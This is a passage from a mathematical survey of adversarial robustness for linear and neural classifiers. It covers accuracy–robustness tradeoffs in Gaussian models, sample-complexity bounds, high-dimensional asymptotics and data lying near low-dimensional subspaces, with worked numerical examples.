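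The mismatch can also arise under ℓ2 perturbations if the coordinates have unequal variances. For a general covariance matrix Σ, the adversary chooses the permitted z that minimises (μ − z)·Σ⁻¹(μ − z), and the best weights are then Σ⁻¹(μ − z). Suppose there are two coordinates with means 2 and 0.4 and standard deviations 1 and 0.1. The second is more informative, since its mean is four standard deviations from zero, but an attack of radius 0.5 can cancel that mean. The standard optimum gives the second coordinate twenty times the weight of the first, and has a standard risk of 0.000004 and an adversarial risk of 0.50. The robust optimum weights the two almost equally, and has a standard risk of 0.007 and an adversarial risk of 0.046.

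Unequal class sizes have a similar effect. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) gives the label +1 probability π and sets σ = 1. The most accurate classifier predicts +1 when the projection of x onto the direction of μ exceeds q/(2‖μ‖₂), where q = ln((1 − π)/π). For the most robust classifier under ℓ2 perturbations, the threshold is q/(2(‖μ‖₂ − ε)). The attack brings the classes closer together, so x carries less information about the label and the best prediction depends more on the class sizes.

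In their example ‖μ‖₂ = 1, π = 0.2 and ε = 0.5. The threshold moves from 0.69 to 1.39, which lowers the adversarial risk from 0.208 to 0.186 and raises the standard risk from 0.112 to 0.137. The added standard errors fall on the rarer class, +1, whose error rate without any attack rises from 38% to 65%. Always predicting −1, which ignores x, would have an adversarial risk of 0.2, so the most robust classifier is only slightly better.

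A larger class of functions cannot remove this conflict. Dobriban and colleagues show that for every classifier, including any neural network, some threshold rule in the direction of μ has standard and adversarial risks that are both at least as low. Their proof uses Gaussian isoperimetry, the fact that among all sets with a given probability under a normal distribution, half-spaces gain the least probability when one adds every point within ε of the set.

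With three classes, the optimal robust classifier may never predict one of them. Let the classes be equally likely and follow N(−1, 1), N(0, 1) and N(1, 1). Without an attack, assigning the interval from −0.5 to 0.5 to the middle class gives a risk of 0.411, compared with 0.439 for never predicting that class. With ε = 0.3, the adversarial risks are 0.561 and 0.495, so it is better to ignore the middle class. The best thresholds can therefore jump when ε or the class sizes change slightly. A region narrower than 2ε is useless under attack, because the adversary can push every point in it across one of its borders. Dobriban and colleagues conjecture that interval rules like these are optimal among all classifiers, but prove it only when the middle class is rare enough.

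### What robust ERM learns from a sample

Convex surrogates can fail to minimise adversarial risk, but for two balanced Gaussian classes and linear classifiers without an offset, they find the direction that minimises it. The worst-case margin is normal with mean μ·θ − ε‖θ‖* and standard deviation σ‖θ‖₂. Among weight vectors of equal length, the standard deviation is the same, so the adversarial risk and the average of any strictly decreasing loss are both lowest where the mean is largest. Dobriban and colleagues prove this, assuming the mean is positive in some direction. They also state that for unequal classes, a convex loss leads to the same weights with an offset of zero. This cannot be right as stated, because even without an adversary, the logistic loss on such data is minimised at an offset of q.

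The same argument works for a general covariance Σ, with √(θ·Σθ) in place of σ‖θ‖₂. So with the logistic loss and unlimited data, robust ERM finds the robust direction without estimating Σ.

For finite samples, the linear loss −m is the easiest to analyse, with ‖θ‖₂ limited to 1 so that the minimum exists. The robust ERM objective is then −(μ̂·θ − ε‖θ‖*), where μ̂ is the average of yᵢxᵢ over the sample. Under ℓ∞ perturbations, the minimiser is the soft-thresholded μ̂, scaled to length 1. This is the formula for the best classifier with μ̂ in place of μ, and the learner obtains it by minimising a loss, without assuming Gaussian data.

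In the example with one strong and a hundred weak coordinates and ε = 0.5, each weak coordinate of μ̂ has mean 0.3 and standard deviation 1/√n. It gets a positive weight only if it exceeds 0.5 by chance. For a typical sample, the formulas give roughly the following.

| n | Weak coordinates in use | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27 | 0.011 | 0.27 |
| 25 | 16 | 0.014 | 0.12 |
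| 100 | 2 | 0.022 | 0.069 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.023 | 0.067 |

More data lowers the adversarial risk but doubles the standard risk. With a small sample, the trained classifier keeps some weak coordinates by chance, and these improve its accuracy when there is no attack. Dobriban and colleagues report that two earlier papers on linear models, one by Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), found that more training data can widen the gap between robust and standard performance.

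The effect depends on the loss as well as on the distribution. In a simulation by Dobriban and colleagues with five coordinates of mean 0.5, the difference between adversarial and standard risk stayed large under the linear loss as n grew, but shrank under the hinge loss at every radius they tried. The linear loss is unusual because it keeps falling as the margin grows, even on examples that are already safe, so results for it may not apply to the losses people train with.

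### How many more examples robustness needs

Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied this model with ‖μ‖₂ about √d, σ at most d^(1/4)/32 and ℓ∞ perturbations with ε at most 1/4. One labelled example is then enough for a low standard risk, but the number needed for a low adversarial risk grows with the dimension and lies between constant multiples of ε²√d/log d and ε²√d. The lower bound assumes that μ is drawn from a normal distribution.

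The formula for the adversarial risk shows why. Let d = 10,000, let every coordinate of μ be 1, and take ε = 0.25 and σ = 5, which follows the same scaling with a larger constant. The classifier θ = y₁x₁, made from a single example, equals μ plus noise. The noise in different coordinates largely cancels in the signal μ·θ, and the standard risk is about 0.00004. But the adversary's term ε‖θ‖₁ sums absolute values, so the noise does not cancel. It raises the average absolute weight from 1 to 4.1, so the attack subtracts slightly more than the whole signal and the adversarial risk is about 0.53. Averaging five examples reduces the noise enough to lower the adversarial risk to about 0.00002.

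If σ grows as d^(1/4) with everything else fixed, bringing the adversarial risk below one half takes about one example for d = 10,000 and about a hundred for d = 100 million. With the constant 1/32 in place of 1/2, a single example gives a robust classifier until d reaches several hundred million. The √d growth therefore appears only in very large dimensions, at least for this classifier.

Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of image datasets of increasing size, and for each size kept the best result over several training radii and model sizes. Reaching a given accuracy under attack took far more images than reaching it without one. (In the Gaussian model, unlabelled examples can supply the extra data, as later papers showed.)

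Bhagoji and colleagues removed the logarithmic gap between the two bounds by calculating, for every n, the lowest expected adversarial risk that any learning rule can reach when μ has a normal prior. The earlier lower bound counted only cases where the adversary can make the two classes indistinguishable after n examples. The exact formula also counts cases where the classes remain distinguishable but overlap because of the noise.

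Schmidt's classifier, sign(μ̂·x), is not a good choice outside Schmidt's regime, which has very low noise. With more data, the classifier approaches the standard optimum, sign(μ·x), whose adversarial risk is 0.80 in the example with one strong coordinate. In *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020) replaced this classifier with an estimator whose excess risk goes to zero for any μ and Σ, as long as the best adversarial risk is clearly below 1/2.

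1. Estimate the mean μ̂ and the covariance Σ̂ from the sample.
2. Find the permitted shift ẑ that minimises (μ̂ − z)·Σ̂⁻¹(μ̂ − z).
3. Use the weights Σ̂⁻¹(μ̂ − ẑ).

This plug-in estimator is structure-aware and relies on the Gaussian form of the optimum. Its guarantee depends on r, twice the distance from μ − z to the origin in units of the noise, so that the best adversarial risk is Φ(−r/2). The excess adversarial risk is at most of order

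r · e^(−r²/8) · d/n,

and no estimator can guarantee less than order (1/r) · e^(−r²/8) · d/n over all Gaussian pairs with the same r. For a fixed r, the minimax rate is therefore d/n.

The lower bound follows from a known lower bound for standard classification. For every Gaussian pair with centres ±μ′, there is an adversarial problem in which the worst shift moves the centres to ±μ′. Any classifier's excess adversarial risk in that problem is at least its excess standard risk on the shifted pair. Robust learning at a given r is therefore at least as hard as standard learning at the same r.

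In a simulation with 50 dimensions and ε = 0.1, Dan and colleagues set the first coordinate of μ to 0.1 plus a constant and the others to 0.1, which the adversary can cancel. The excess risk of the plug-in estimator fell towards zero, while that of sign(μ̂·x) levelled off. When the constant is 1, the formula gives a level of 0.041.

In this theory, requiring robustness increases the excess risk by reducing r. With σ = 1, ‖μ‖₂ = 4 and an ℓ2 attack of radius 1, r falls from 8 to 6. The factor e^(−r²/8) rises from e^(−8) to e^(−4.5), so for the same n the excess risk is about 33 times as large. If ε is of order 1/‖μ‖₂ or smaller, the standard and adversarial rates differ by at most a constant factor. If ‖μ‖₂ is of order √d or more and ε is of order d/‖μ‖₂ or more, the adversarial rate can be slower by a factor exponential in d.

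For equal variances and ℓ∞ attacks, the plug-in formula with Σ = I gives the same classifier as robust ERM with the linear loss, so knowing the model brings no advantage. When variances are unequal, the linear loss performs worse because it ignores Σ. In the two-coordinate example it leads to θ = μ, with an adversarial risk of 0.058 instead of 0.046, however large the sample.

### When the sample and the dimension grow together

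A rate such as d/n describes the error up to a constant once n is much larger than d. Another line of work calculates the error itself, keeping the ratio n/d fixed while both grow to infinity. In this limit, averages over many coordinates stop fluctuating, so a quantity that depends on a random sample converges to a fixed number.

For the linear loss and ℓ2 perturbations, the calculation is short. Robust ERM returns the direction of μ̂, which is μ plus noise of squared length close to σ²d/n. This noise is almost perpendicular to μ, so μ·μ̂ tends to ‖μ‖₂² and ‖μ̂‖₂² to ‖μ‖₂² + σ²d/n. The adversarial risk tends to

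Φ( ε/σ − ‖μ‖₂² / (σ √(‖μ‖₂² + σ²d/n)) ).

With ‖μ‖₂ = 2 and σ = 1, this gives the following risks.

| n/d | Standard risk | Adversarial risk, ε = 0.5 | Adversarial risk, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.079 | 0.180 | 0.339 |
| 1 | 0.037 | 0.099 | 0.215 |
| 4 | 0.026 | 0.075 | 0.174 |
| Unlimited | 0.023 | 0.067 | 0.159 |

Having only one example for every four dimensions raises standard risk by 0.056, and adversarial risk by 0.113 at ε = 0.5 and 0.181 at ε = 1. The error in the estimated direction is the same in all three cases, but the attack moves more examples close to the boundary, where a small error in direction can change how they are classified.

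For the logistic and other non-linear losses, the minimiser has no explicit formula, so theorists derive equations for a few summary numbers instead. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022) did this for Gaussian mixtures. Taheri and co-workers (2023) gave a related analysis, as did Tanner and co-workers (2024) for classification with an ℓ2 penalty. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, extended these analyses to other combinations of attack norm and penalty. They draw x from a single Gaussian and generate the labels from a hidden weight vector θ⋆, possibly with noise. They keep n/d fixed and scale ε so that the attack's effect on the classifier's score stays comparable with the spread of the scores.

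Three numbers determine the risks of robust ERM: the overlap of its weight vector θ̂ with θ⋆, the ℓ2 norm of θ̂, and its norm in the dual of the attack's norm. A system of equations in a few unknowns predicts all three from n/d, ε, the loss and the penalty, without training. The standard risk depends only on the angle between θ̂ and θ⋆ and on the label noise. The boundary risk also depends on a = ε‖θ̂‖*/‖θ̂‖₂, the furthest the attack can move the score, measured in the score's standard deviations.

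With noiseless labels and a = 0.5, raising the cosine of the angle from 0.80 to 0.95 lowers the standard risk from 0.205 to 0.101 but raises the boundary risk from 0.240 to 0.288. The boundary risk rises because a more accurate classifier correctly classifies more of the points near its boundary, and those are the points an attack can turn into errors. The adversarial risk still falls, from 0.444 to 0.389.

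The penalty affects both the angle and a. Vilucchio and colleagues conclude that penalising the dual of the attack norm can significantly improve both robustness and accuracy, and that when data are scarce, the choice of norm matters more as ε grows. Earlier bounds from Rademacher complexity had suggested the same norm, but could not predict the size of the benefit.

With the linear loss and ℓ∞ perturbations, adding λ‖θ‖₁ to the objective has the same effect as raising the training radius from ε to ε + λ. In the example with a hundred weak coordinates, λ = 0.2 reduces the adversarial risk at n = 25 from 0.12 to 0.072, almost as low as at n = 100 without a penalty. A moderate penalty on ‖θ‖₂ leaves the direction of θ unchanged, so it doesn't affect the adversarial risk. The benefit of the ℓ1 penalty depends on μ. If the weak coordinates had means of 0.7 instead of 0.3, they would be useful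 even under attack. With unlimited data, the same ℓ1 penalty would then set their weights to zero and raise the adversarial risk from 0.006 to 0.067.

All these risks hold the label fixed throughout the perturbation set, even where an attack moves x across the true boundary. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, count only attacks that leave the true score x·θ⋆ unchanged. With ℓ2 perturbations and noise-free labels, an adversary restricted in this way does exactly as much harm as an unrestricted one whose budget is multiplied by the sine of the angle between θ̂ and θ⋆. If the cosine of that angle is 0.9, a restricted budget of 0.5 is equivalent to an unrestricted budget of about 0.22. Some of the adversarial risk in the fixed-label theory therefore comes from perturbations that change the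 correct answer. Vilucchio et al. also find that adding parameters beyond what the data require can help or hurt, depending on which attacks are counted and how many parameters there are.

The asymptotic formulas for robust ERM describe the minimiser, whereas adversarial training follows a path towards it and may stop before reaching it. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) analyses that path for linear models on a mixture of two Gaussians. Each step of stochastic gradient descent uses a fresh example and its exact worst ℓ2 perturbation. As the dimension d grows, the adversarial risk during training concentrates around a single curve, which solves a system of differential equations. One can therefore predict the learning curve from the means, covariances and learning rate.

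For least-squares regression on a single Gaussian, Sabelli proves that no constant learning rate guarantees that every stretch of training brings the weights closer to the adversarial optimum. Such learning rates do exist for ordinary least squares without label noise, because every example has zero loss at the solution and the steps shrink to zero. In adversarial training, every example has positive loss unless the weights are zero, so individual examples keep moving the weights. When training does converge, it ends at the solution of a ridge regression whose penalty depends on the attack radius and the learning rate through a fixed-point equation. The learning rate therefore affects which classifier adversarial training returns, although it doesn't appear in the robust ERM objective.

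## Data on a low-dimensional subspace that the learner does not model

In the Gaussian models above, every coordinate has its own noise. Javanmard and Mehrabi instead study data in which a few hidden factors generate all d coordinates. They cite estimates that MNIST images, with 784 pixels, vary locally in about 14 dimensions, and CIFAR-10 images, with 3,072 colour values, in about 35. They ask whether accuracy and robustness still conflict for such data, and whether a learner must know the structure to benefit from it.

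### The latent model

The label is +1 with probability π. Given y, a hidden vector z with k coordinates follows N(yμ, I), and the observed input is

x = φ(Wz).

Here W is a d × k matrix with linearly independent columns. The function φ (unrelated to the surrogate loss φ) acts on each coordinate separately, and its slope is at least some constant c > 0. The learner sees x and y but not z, W or φ.

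In the simplest example, there is one factor, W is a column of ones and φ(t) = t, so x consists of d copies of z. An ℓ2 adversary with budget ε can shift all the copies equally by at most ε/√d each. A classifier that averages the copies is therefore hard to attack when d is large. A classifier that uses only the first copy is no harder to attack when d is large, because the adversary can shift that copy by ε.

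For general W and φ, anyone who knows both can recover z from x exactly. The most accurate classifier then answers +1 when z·μ > q/2, with q = ln((1 − π)/π). Written in terms of x, it is

h*(x) = sign( φ⁻¹(x) · W(WᵀW)⁻¹μ − q/2 ).

For balanced classes, its standard risk is Φ(−‖μ‖₂), whatever the number of coordinates. Its boundary risk depends on the smallest singular value σ_min(W), the smallest factor by which W stretches a vector. An attack that moves x by ε moves φ⁻¹(x) by at most ε/c, and this changes the score z·μ by at most ε‖μ‖₂/(c σ_min). The score has standard deviation ‖μ‖₂ within each class, so the attack moves it by at most ε/(c σ_min) standard deviations. The standard normal density never exceeds 1/√(2π), and therefore

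BR(h*) ≤ ε / ( √(2π) c σ_min(W) ).

For an attack in an ℓp norm with p ≥ 2, the ball of radius ε fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius ε d^(1/2 − 1/p), so the boundary risk of h* tends to zero whenever ε d^(1/2 − 1/p)/σ_min(W) does. Javanmard and Mehrabi prove the same result for a second model, in which z follows N(0, I) and the probability of the label +1 increases with a linear function of z, as in logistic regression.

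Suppose the rows of W have length 1 and its singular values are all equal. Each singular value is then √(d/k), so under an ℓ2 attack the bound shrinks as d/k, the number of coordinates per factor, grows. Under an ℓ∞ attack, the ratio becomes ε√d/√(d/k) = ε√k, which does not depend on d. In the example with d copies of z, an ℓ∞ adversary can shift every copy by ε, which is equivalent to shifting z by ε, regardless of the number of copies.

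Low-dimensional data alone do not make boundary risk small. Javanmard and Mehrabi show this with the classifier sign(x₁), which uses only one coordinate. They take φ(t) = t, random rows of length 1 and a random μ with entries from N(0, 1/k). Given the label, x₁ has variance 1, and the adversary can shift it by ε. The average boundary risk is Φ(ε/√(1 + 1/k)) − 1/2. For ε = 1, this lies between 0.26 and 0.34 for every k and d.

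### Why robust ERM stays in the subspace

Robust ERM does not use W or φ, but Javanmard and Mehrabi prove that its boundary risk also tends to zero if φ(t) = t, the classifier is sign(x·θ) and the loss is strictly decreasing. In the first half of the proof, they show that the weight vector found by robust ERM lies in the subspace that contains the data.

1. Every training input has the form Wz, so it lies in the subspace that the columns of W span. Split θ into a part θ₁ inside this subspace and a part θ₀ perpendicular to it.
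2. Since xᵢ·θ₀ = 0 for every training input, the clean margin yᵢxᵢ·θ equals yᵢxᵢ·θ₁. The part θ₀ has no effect on it.
3. Under ℓ2 attack, the worst-case margin is yᵢxᵢ·θ − ε‖θ‖₂, where ‖θ‖₂ = √(‖θ₁‖₂² + ‖θ₀‖₂²). Any non-zero θ₀ therefore lowers the worst-case margin of every training example.
4. The loss is strictly decreasing, so deleting θ₀ reduces the loss on every example. A minimiser must have θ₀ = 0.

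The second half bounds the boundary risk of any weight vector in the subspace. The margin y x·θ is normal with standard deviation ‖Wᵀθ‖₂, and the boundary risk is the probability that it lies between 0 and ε‖θ‖₂. This is at most ε‖θ‖₂/(√(2π)‖Wᵀθ‖₂). For θ in the subspace, ‖Wᵀθ‖₂ is at least σ_min(W)‖θ‖₂, so

BR(θ) ≤ ε / ( √(2π) σ_min(W) ).

With σ_min = √(d/k), d = 300 and ε = 1, the bound is 0.40 for k = 300, 0.13 for k = 30 and 0.04 for k = 3. This matches the bound for h* with c = 1. The classifier sign(x₁) does not benefit because its weight vector lies mostly outside the subspace. With equal singular values, only a fraction k/d of its squared length is inside, which exactly cancels the gain from σ_min.

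The theorem covers test attacks in any ℓp norm with p ≥ 2, but its learner trains against ℓ2 perturbations. If the learner trains against ℓ∞ perturbations instead, step 3 can fail. For example, let W be the single column (2, 1). The weight vectors (0.5, 0) and (0.4, 0.2) then give the same margins, but only the second lies in the subspace. The first has the smaller ℓ1 norm, 0.5 compared with 0.6, so robust ERM selects it over the second.

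The conclusion still holds with a small change to the proof. The minimiser's ℓ1 norm is at most that of its projection onto the subspace, since the projection would otherwise have a lower loss. The projection's ℓ1 norm is at most √d times its ℓ2 norm. The boundary risk under ℓ∞ attack is therefore at most ε√d/(√(2π) σ_min), as in the theorem.

### Simulations and a test on digit images

Javanmard and Mehrabi simulated robust ERM with the logistic loss on n = 300 examples in d = 100 dimensions, with k between 1 and 100. They took φ to be the identity, a piecewise-linear function with a kink at zero, t + sign(t)t², or tanh(t). (They print two formulas for the piecewise-linear function, only one of which is increasing.) For each φ, the boundary risk at ε = 1 fell towards zero as k decreased.

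The theorem about robust ERM covers only the identity. The other three functions put the data on a curved or bent surface, and tanh also violates the condition on the slope because it flattens for large inputs. The simulations therefore suggest that the effect extends beyond the theorem. The theorem's bound is loose even for the identity. The entries of W came from N(0, 1/k), which makes σ_min about √(d/k) − 1, so the bound at ε = 1 is about 0.18 for k = 10 and exceeds 1 as k approaches 100.

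Their image experiment tested the Bayes classifier, not robust ERM. They fitted mixtures of Gaussians, each concentrated near a low-dimensional subspace, to the zeros and sixes of MNIST, and generated 5,000 new images from these mixtures. Because they knew the distribution of the new images, they could compute the Bayes classifier exactly. At an ℓ2 radius of 12, its measured boundary risk fell to zero as the latent dimension decreased. They also attacked one randomly chosen six at each latent dimension. The radius needed for the attack to succeed was 22.6 at dimension 1, 11 at dimension 10 and 7 at dimension 100.

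These radii are large, since no two images with 784 pixel values between 0 and 1 can be more than 28 apart. Javanmard and Mehrabi trained a separate neural network on the generated images, computed perturbations that raised the network's loss, and tested the Bayes classifier on the perturbed images. Attacking the Bayes classifier directly could succeed at smaller radii, so the measured boundary risks are lower bounds.

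### Boundary risk is not accuracy

Javanmard and Mehrabi write in their introduction that robust ERM produces models that "are robust and also generalize well". The theorem doesn't show that the models generalize well, because its bound applies to every weight vector in the subspace, including useless ones.

Suppose WᵀW is a multiple of the identity and θ = Wα, with α perpendicular to μ. The score x·θ is then a multiple of z·α, which has mean zero for both labels, so the classifier does no better than chance. It still satisfies the bound on the boundary risk. With d = 300, k = 3 and ε = 1, its boundary risk is 0.04, but its standard risk is 0.5 and its adversarial risk is 0.54. The theorem does not rule out robust ERM returning this classifier.

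A separate argument shows that robust ERM does better. If all the singular values equal σ, a weight vector θ = Wα gives the margin y z·β with β = σ²α, and ‖θ‖₂ = ‖β‖₂/σ. Robust ERM on the observed inputs with radius ε is therefore equivalent to robust ERM on the hidden factors with radius ε/σ. The learner solves a k-dimensional problem against a weaker adversary without knowing k or W, so the results for Gaussian classes in full dimension apply with k in place of d.

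The table uses the earlier formula for the linear loss, with ‖μ‖₂ = 2, n = 300, d = 300 and ε = 1.

| k | Standard risk, robust ERM | Boundary risk, robust ERM | Boundary risk, chance classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.037 | 0.178 | 0.341 |
| 30 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.124 |
| 3 | 0.023 | 0.006 | 0.040 |

Both risks of robust ERM fall as k decreases. The boundary risk falls because the attack is weaker relative to the hidden factors, and the standard risk falls because the 300 examples have to determine only k weights. Both risks are much lower than those of the chance classifier, whose boundary risk is close to the theorem's bound. The bound is loose for an accurate classifier because few examples lie near its decision boundary.

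When the singular values differ, σ_min can be misleading. Suppose two factors have singular values 10 and 0.1, with μ = (2, 0) and ε = 1. The bound is then 4, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. With unlimited data, robust ERM puts all its weight on the first factor and has a boundary risk of 0.006. If instead μ = (0, 2), the whole signal lies along the direction that W shrinks, and the adversary can erase it.

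### When there is no usable minimiser

The proof assumes that a minimiser exists and is nonzero, but neither is guaranteed. If some linear classifier correctly classifies the whole perturbation set of every training example, scaling up its weights drives the logistic loss towards zero, but no finite weight vector reaches it. The loss also approaches zero when we scale up a weight vector that lies partly outside the subspace, provided its worst-case margins are positive, so Step 4 no longer determines which direction training takes.

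The opposite problem arises when the attack is strong. The zero vector, which classifies nothing, minimises the robust logistic loss whenever the average of the vectors yᵢxᵢ has length at most ε. Javanmard and Mehrabi also ran their simulations with ε = 2 and ε = 4. When φ is the identity and ε = 4, the average typically has length at most 4 once k reaches about 7, so the boundary risks in those runs depend on where the solver stopped.

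### The scale of the data

The theorem also relies on the distance between the class centres increasing with d while ε stays fixed. This distance is 2√(d/k)‖μ‖₂ when the rows of W have length 1 and its singular values are equal. If W preserves distances instead, all its singular values are 1, and the bound for ε = 1 is 0.40 in every dimension.

One could also let the attack grow with the typical length of the inputs, which is of order √d. For ε = 0.05√d, the bound is 0.02√k for any d, which gives 0.03 for k = 3 and 0.11 for k = 30. Having fewer factors still lowers the bound, but adding coordinates for the same factors no longer does. The boundary risk in the theorem therefore vanishes both because the data are low-dimensional and because the attack becomes small relative to the inputs as d grows.

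### Ordinary training can also remove the perpendicular part

Step 3 needs only a penalty that increases with ‖θ‖₂. The ridge penalty λ‖θ‖₂² is one, so the minimiser of ordinary ERM with this penalty also lies in the subspace and satisfies the same bound, even though training uses no perturbed examples. Gradient descent on the ordinary loss does equally well if it starts at zero, because every gradient is a linear combination of training inputs, so the iterates stay in the subspace.

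Ordinary training from a random start without a penalty, by contrast, leaves θ₀ at its initial value, because the gradient has no perpendicular part. In an example with d = 300, k = 3, equal singular values, ‖μ‖₂ = 2 and ε = 1, each initial weight has variance 1/d. Training with the logistic loss on unlimited data then gives θ₁ a length of 0.4, while θ₀ keeps a length of about 1. The boundary risk is 0.019, compared with 0.006 without θ₀. As d grows with k fixed, θ₁ shrinks but θ₀ doesn't, and the boundary risk tends to 0.017 instead of zero. The standard risk is 0.023 with or without θ₀, so a test on clean data would not reveal the difference.

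In robust training, a gradient step of size η multiplies the perpendicular part θ₀ by 1 − ηεs/‖θ‖₂, where s is the average steepness of the loss at the worst-case margins. A ridge penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖₂² multiplies it by 1 − ηλ. Any positive training radius ε eventually removes θ₀, but a small radius takes many steps. When the data lie exactly in a subspace, robust ERM therefore has an advantage over unpenalised training from a random start, but the theorem does not establish one over ridge regression or unpenalised training from zero.

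### Weak noise outside the subspace

Real data never lie exactly in a subspace. If the inputs vary even slightly in the perpendicular directions, θ₀ does affect the margins, and a learner can use it to fit noise. *Tail Geometry and Statistical Efficiency of Adversarial Ramp Fitting* (Wang, Wang and Chen, 2026) analyses this case. The inputs have a block of signal coordinates and a block of pure noise coordinates with standard deviation τ. The learner minimises the ρ-margin loss under ℓ2 attack, with a limit on the length of the weight vector, without knowing which block is which.

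An analogue of the exact theorem holds for the population risk. If some classifier that uses only the signal block has a surrogate risk below 1/2, every population minimiser gives the noise coordinates zero weight. Setting the noise weights of a nearly optimal vector to zero also lowers the risk by at least a constant times their squared length. If the attack radius is positive, this holds even at τ = 0, where the noise block is constant and only the attack penalises its weights.

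On a finite sample, robust ERM gives weight to the noise. The main example has one signal coordinate, with means ±2 and standard deviation 1, and 32 noise coordinates with τ = 0.15. The attack radius is 0.25, and both ρ and the length of the weight vector are 1. For large n, the expected squared length of the noise weights is about 5.05/n. For the normalised average of yᵢxᵢ, a simpler estimator also computed without knowledge of the signal block, it is 0.18/n, about 28 times smaller. Wang and colleagues measured a ratio of 26.6 in 100 simulated samples of 8,192 examples each.

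They attribute the factor of 28 to two causes. The ρ-margin loss has a slope only between margins 0 and ρ, and only 19% of the examples fall in that range at the optimum, so the learner effectively uses about a fifth of its data. This accounts for a factor of 5.4. The remaining factor of 5.2 arises because the objective is comparatively flat in the noise directions, so small fluctuations in the sample can move the minimiser far.

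The ratio overstates the practical harm. At n = 8,192 the noise weights have length about 0.025, and by the formulas of Wang and colleagues they raise the adversarial risk by less than 0.00001 from its optimum of 0.040. The noise weights vanish as τ tends to zero, in agreement with the exact theorem. Robust training does not explain the large ratio, which is 70 when the learner trains without an attack and 14 when it trains with a radius of 0.5. With ρ = 5, robust ERM instead has slightly lower excess risk.

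The simple average is also sensitive to corrupted training data. Wang and colleagues shifted the noise coordinates of 5% of the training examples by 40 standard deviations each, in a direction that depended on the label. Robust ERM's excess risk on clean data was then about 0.5% of the simple average's.

These results hold when the number of coordinates stays fixed as n grows. Wang and colleagues leave open the case where the number of coordinates also grows. Their solver does not certify that the solution it finds is a global minimum. They disclose that ChatGPT and Codex assisted with the theory and the proofs.

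The linear loss illustrates what happens in high dimension. Under ℓ2 attack, θ again points along the average of yᵢxᵢ, whose perpendicular part has a squared length of about τ²(d − k)/n. The effect therefore depends on the total noise outside the subspace relative to the sample size, not on the noise per coordinate. Let k = 3, ‖μ‖₂ = 2, σ = 1, τ = 0.1, n = 100 and ε = 0.5, so that each outside coordinate has 1% of the variance of a hidden factor. The adversarial risk is 0.068 without the outside noise, 0.076 with 10,000 coordinates and 0.148 with 100,000, while the standard risk rises only from 0.023 to 0.025.

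### Neural networks after ordinary training

The linear argument about random starting weights also applies to the first layer of a network. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, study networks with one hidden layer, in which each unit outputs the positive part of a weighted sum of the inputs. They train only these weights, using the logistic loss on unperturbed inputs. Each gradient is again a combination of training inputs, so the components of the weights orthogonal to the subspace keep their random initial values.

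The network's output therefore changes quickly when x leaves the subspace. If a of the m units are active at x, the part of the output's gradient perpendicular to the subspace has length at least √(a(d − k)/(2md)) with high probability. With half the units active and k much smaller than d, this bound is about 0.5, however long the network trains. Melamed and colleagues also argue that training effectively stops once the smallest margin reaches the order of (log d)². An input with entries of order 1 has length of order √d, so for large d, a perpendicular change that is short relative to the input can reduce the output to zero for an example at that margin.

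A second theorem shows that such perturbations exist, and that a single direction, up to its sign, works for every input in the subspace. The theorem has little bearing on networks of realistic size, because it requires d − k ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²d), which allows at most 8 hidden units when d = 3,072. If a quarter of the units are active and push the output away from the predicted label, the theorem's constants limit the size of the perturbation only to about 45 times the network's output. Melamed and colleagues describe the condition on d − k as a limitation of their technique.

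The remedies are the same as for linear classifiers. Starting with weights of variance 1/d² instead of 1/d lowers the perpendicular gradient to at most 1/√d. An ℓ2 penalty multiplies the outside weights by 1 − ηλ at each step. With d = 784, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, about 37,000 steps bring the gradient to the same level. Melamed and colleagues also trained three-layer networks on MNIST images projected onto 32 dimensions. Smaller starting weights made perpendicular attacks harder but had almost no effect on attacks within the subspace.

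Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, object that this weakness disappears if training runs to convergence. Once the network fits all the data, its weights grow without limit, and their direction approaches one in which each hidden unit's weights are a combination of training inputs, so the initial weights become negligible. In practice training stops at some point, so Haldar and colleagues accept that the initial weights matter, but not that they are the main cause.

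In their own model, the weakness remains after training converges. The data form clusters, each with one label. A matrix with perpendicular columns of length 1 embeds the hidden factors without changing distances, and each cluster then receives its own random shift in all d coordinates, plus a little noise. The shifts are the same for training and test examples, so they help predict the label, and the network gives them weight. An adversary can exploit these weights by moving an input against the shifts of its own class. As d grows with the number of factors fixed, the ℓ2 length this attack needs levels off, while the required ℓ∞ radius tends to zero.

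This seems to contradict Javanmard and Mehrabi's finding that additional coordinates reduce the boundary risk, but the models differ in two ways. First, the distance between classes grows with d in their main example, whereas the embedding of Haldar and colleagues preserves distances. Second, the random shifts add dimensions to the data. Apart from the small noise, the inputs lie in a subspace with one extra dimension per cluster. The attack moves within this larger subspace, so deleting the weights perpendicular to it would not stop the attack.

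Haldar and colleagues added grey borders to MNIST digits, which adds coordinates without changing any distances between images, and found that networks became easier to attack as the border widened. They also trained networks to tell dogs from churches in images with 64, 128 and 320 pixels per side. Accuracy on clean images was about 99% at each resolution and the estimated dimension of the data barely changed, but accuracy under ℓ∞ attack was lower at higher resolution.

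All these networks had ordinary training. Haldar and colleagues suggest, as motivation and without proof, that adversarial training should help because the perturbed examples fill all d dimensions and leave no direction without data. If exact robust ERM on data in a subspace has a minimiser, it also has one whose output doesn't change under perturbations perpendicular to the subspace. To prove this, take any network f and let g(x) = f(Px), where P projects the input orthogonally onto the subspace. The function g is a network of the same size, with projected weights in its first layer. If u lies within ε of a training input in ℓ2 norm, so does Pu, and the worst-case loss of g is therefore no larger than that of f on every training example. Other minimisers may still react to perpendicular perturbations of new inputs, and the argument doesn't show which minimiser adversarial training finds.

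## Well-separated classes and neural networks

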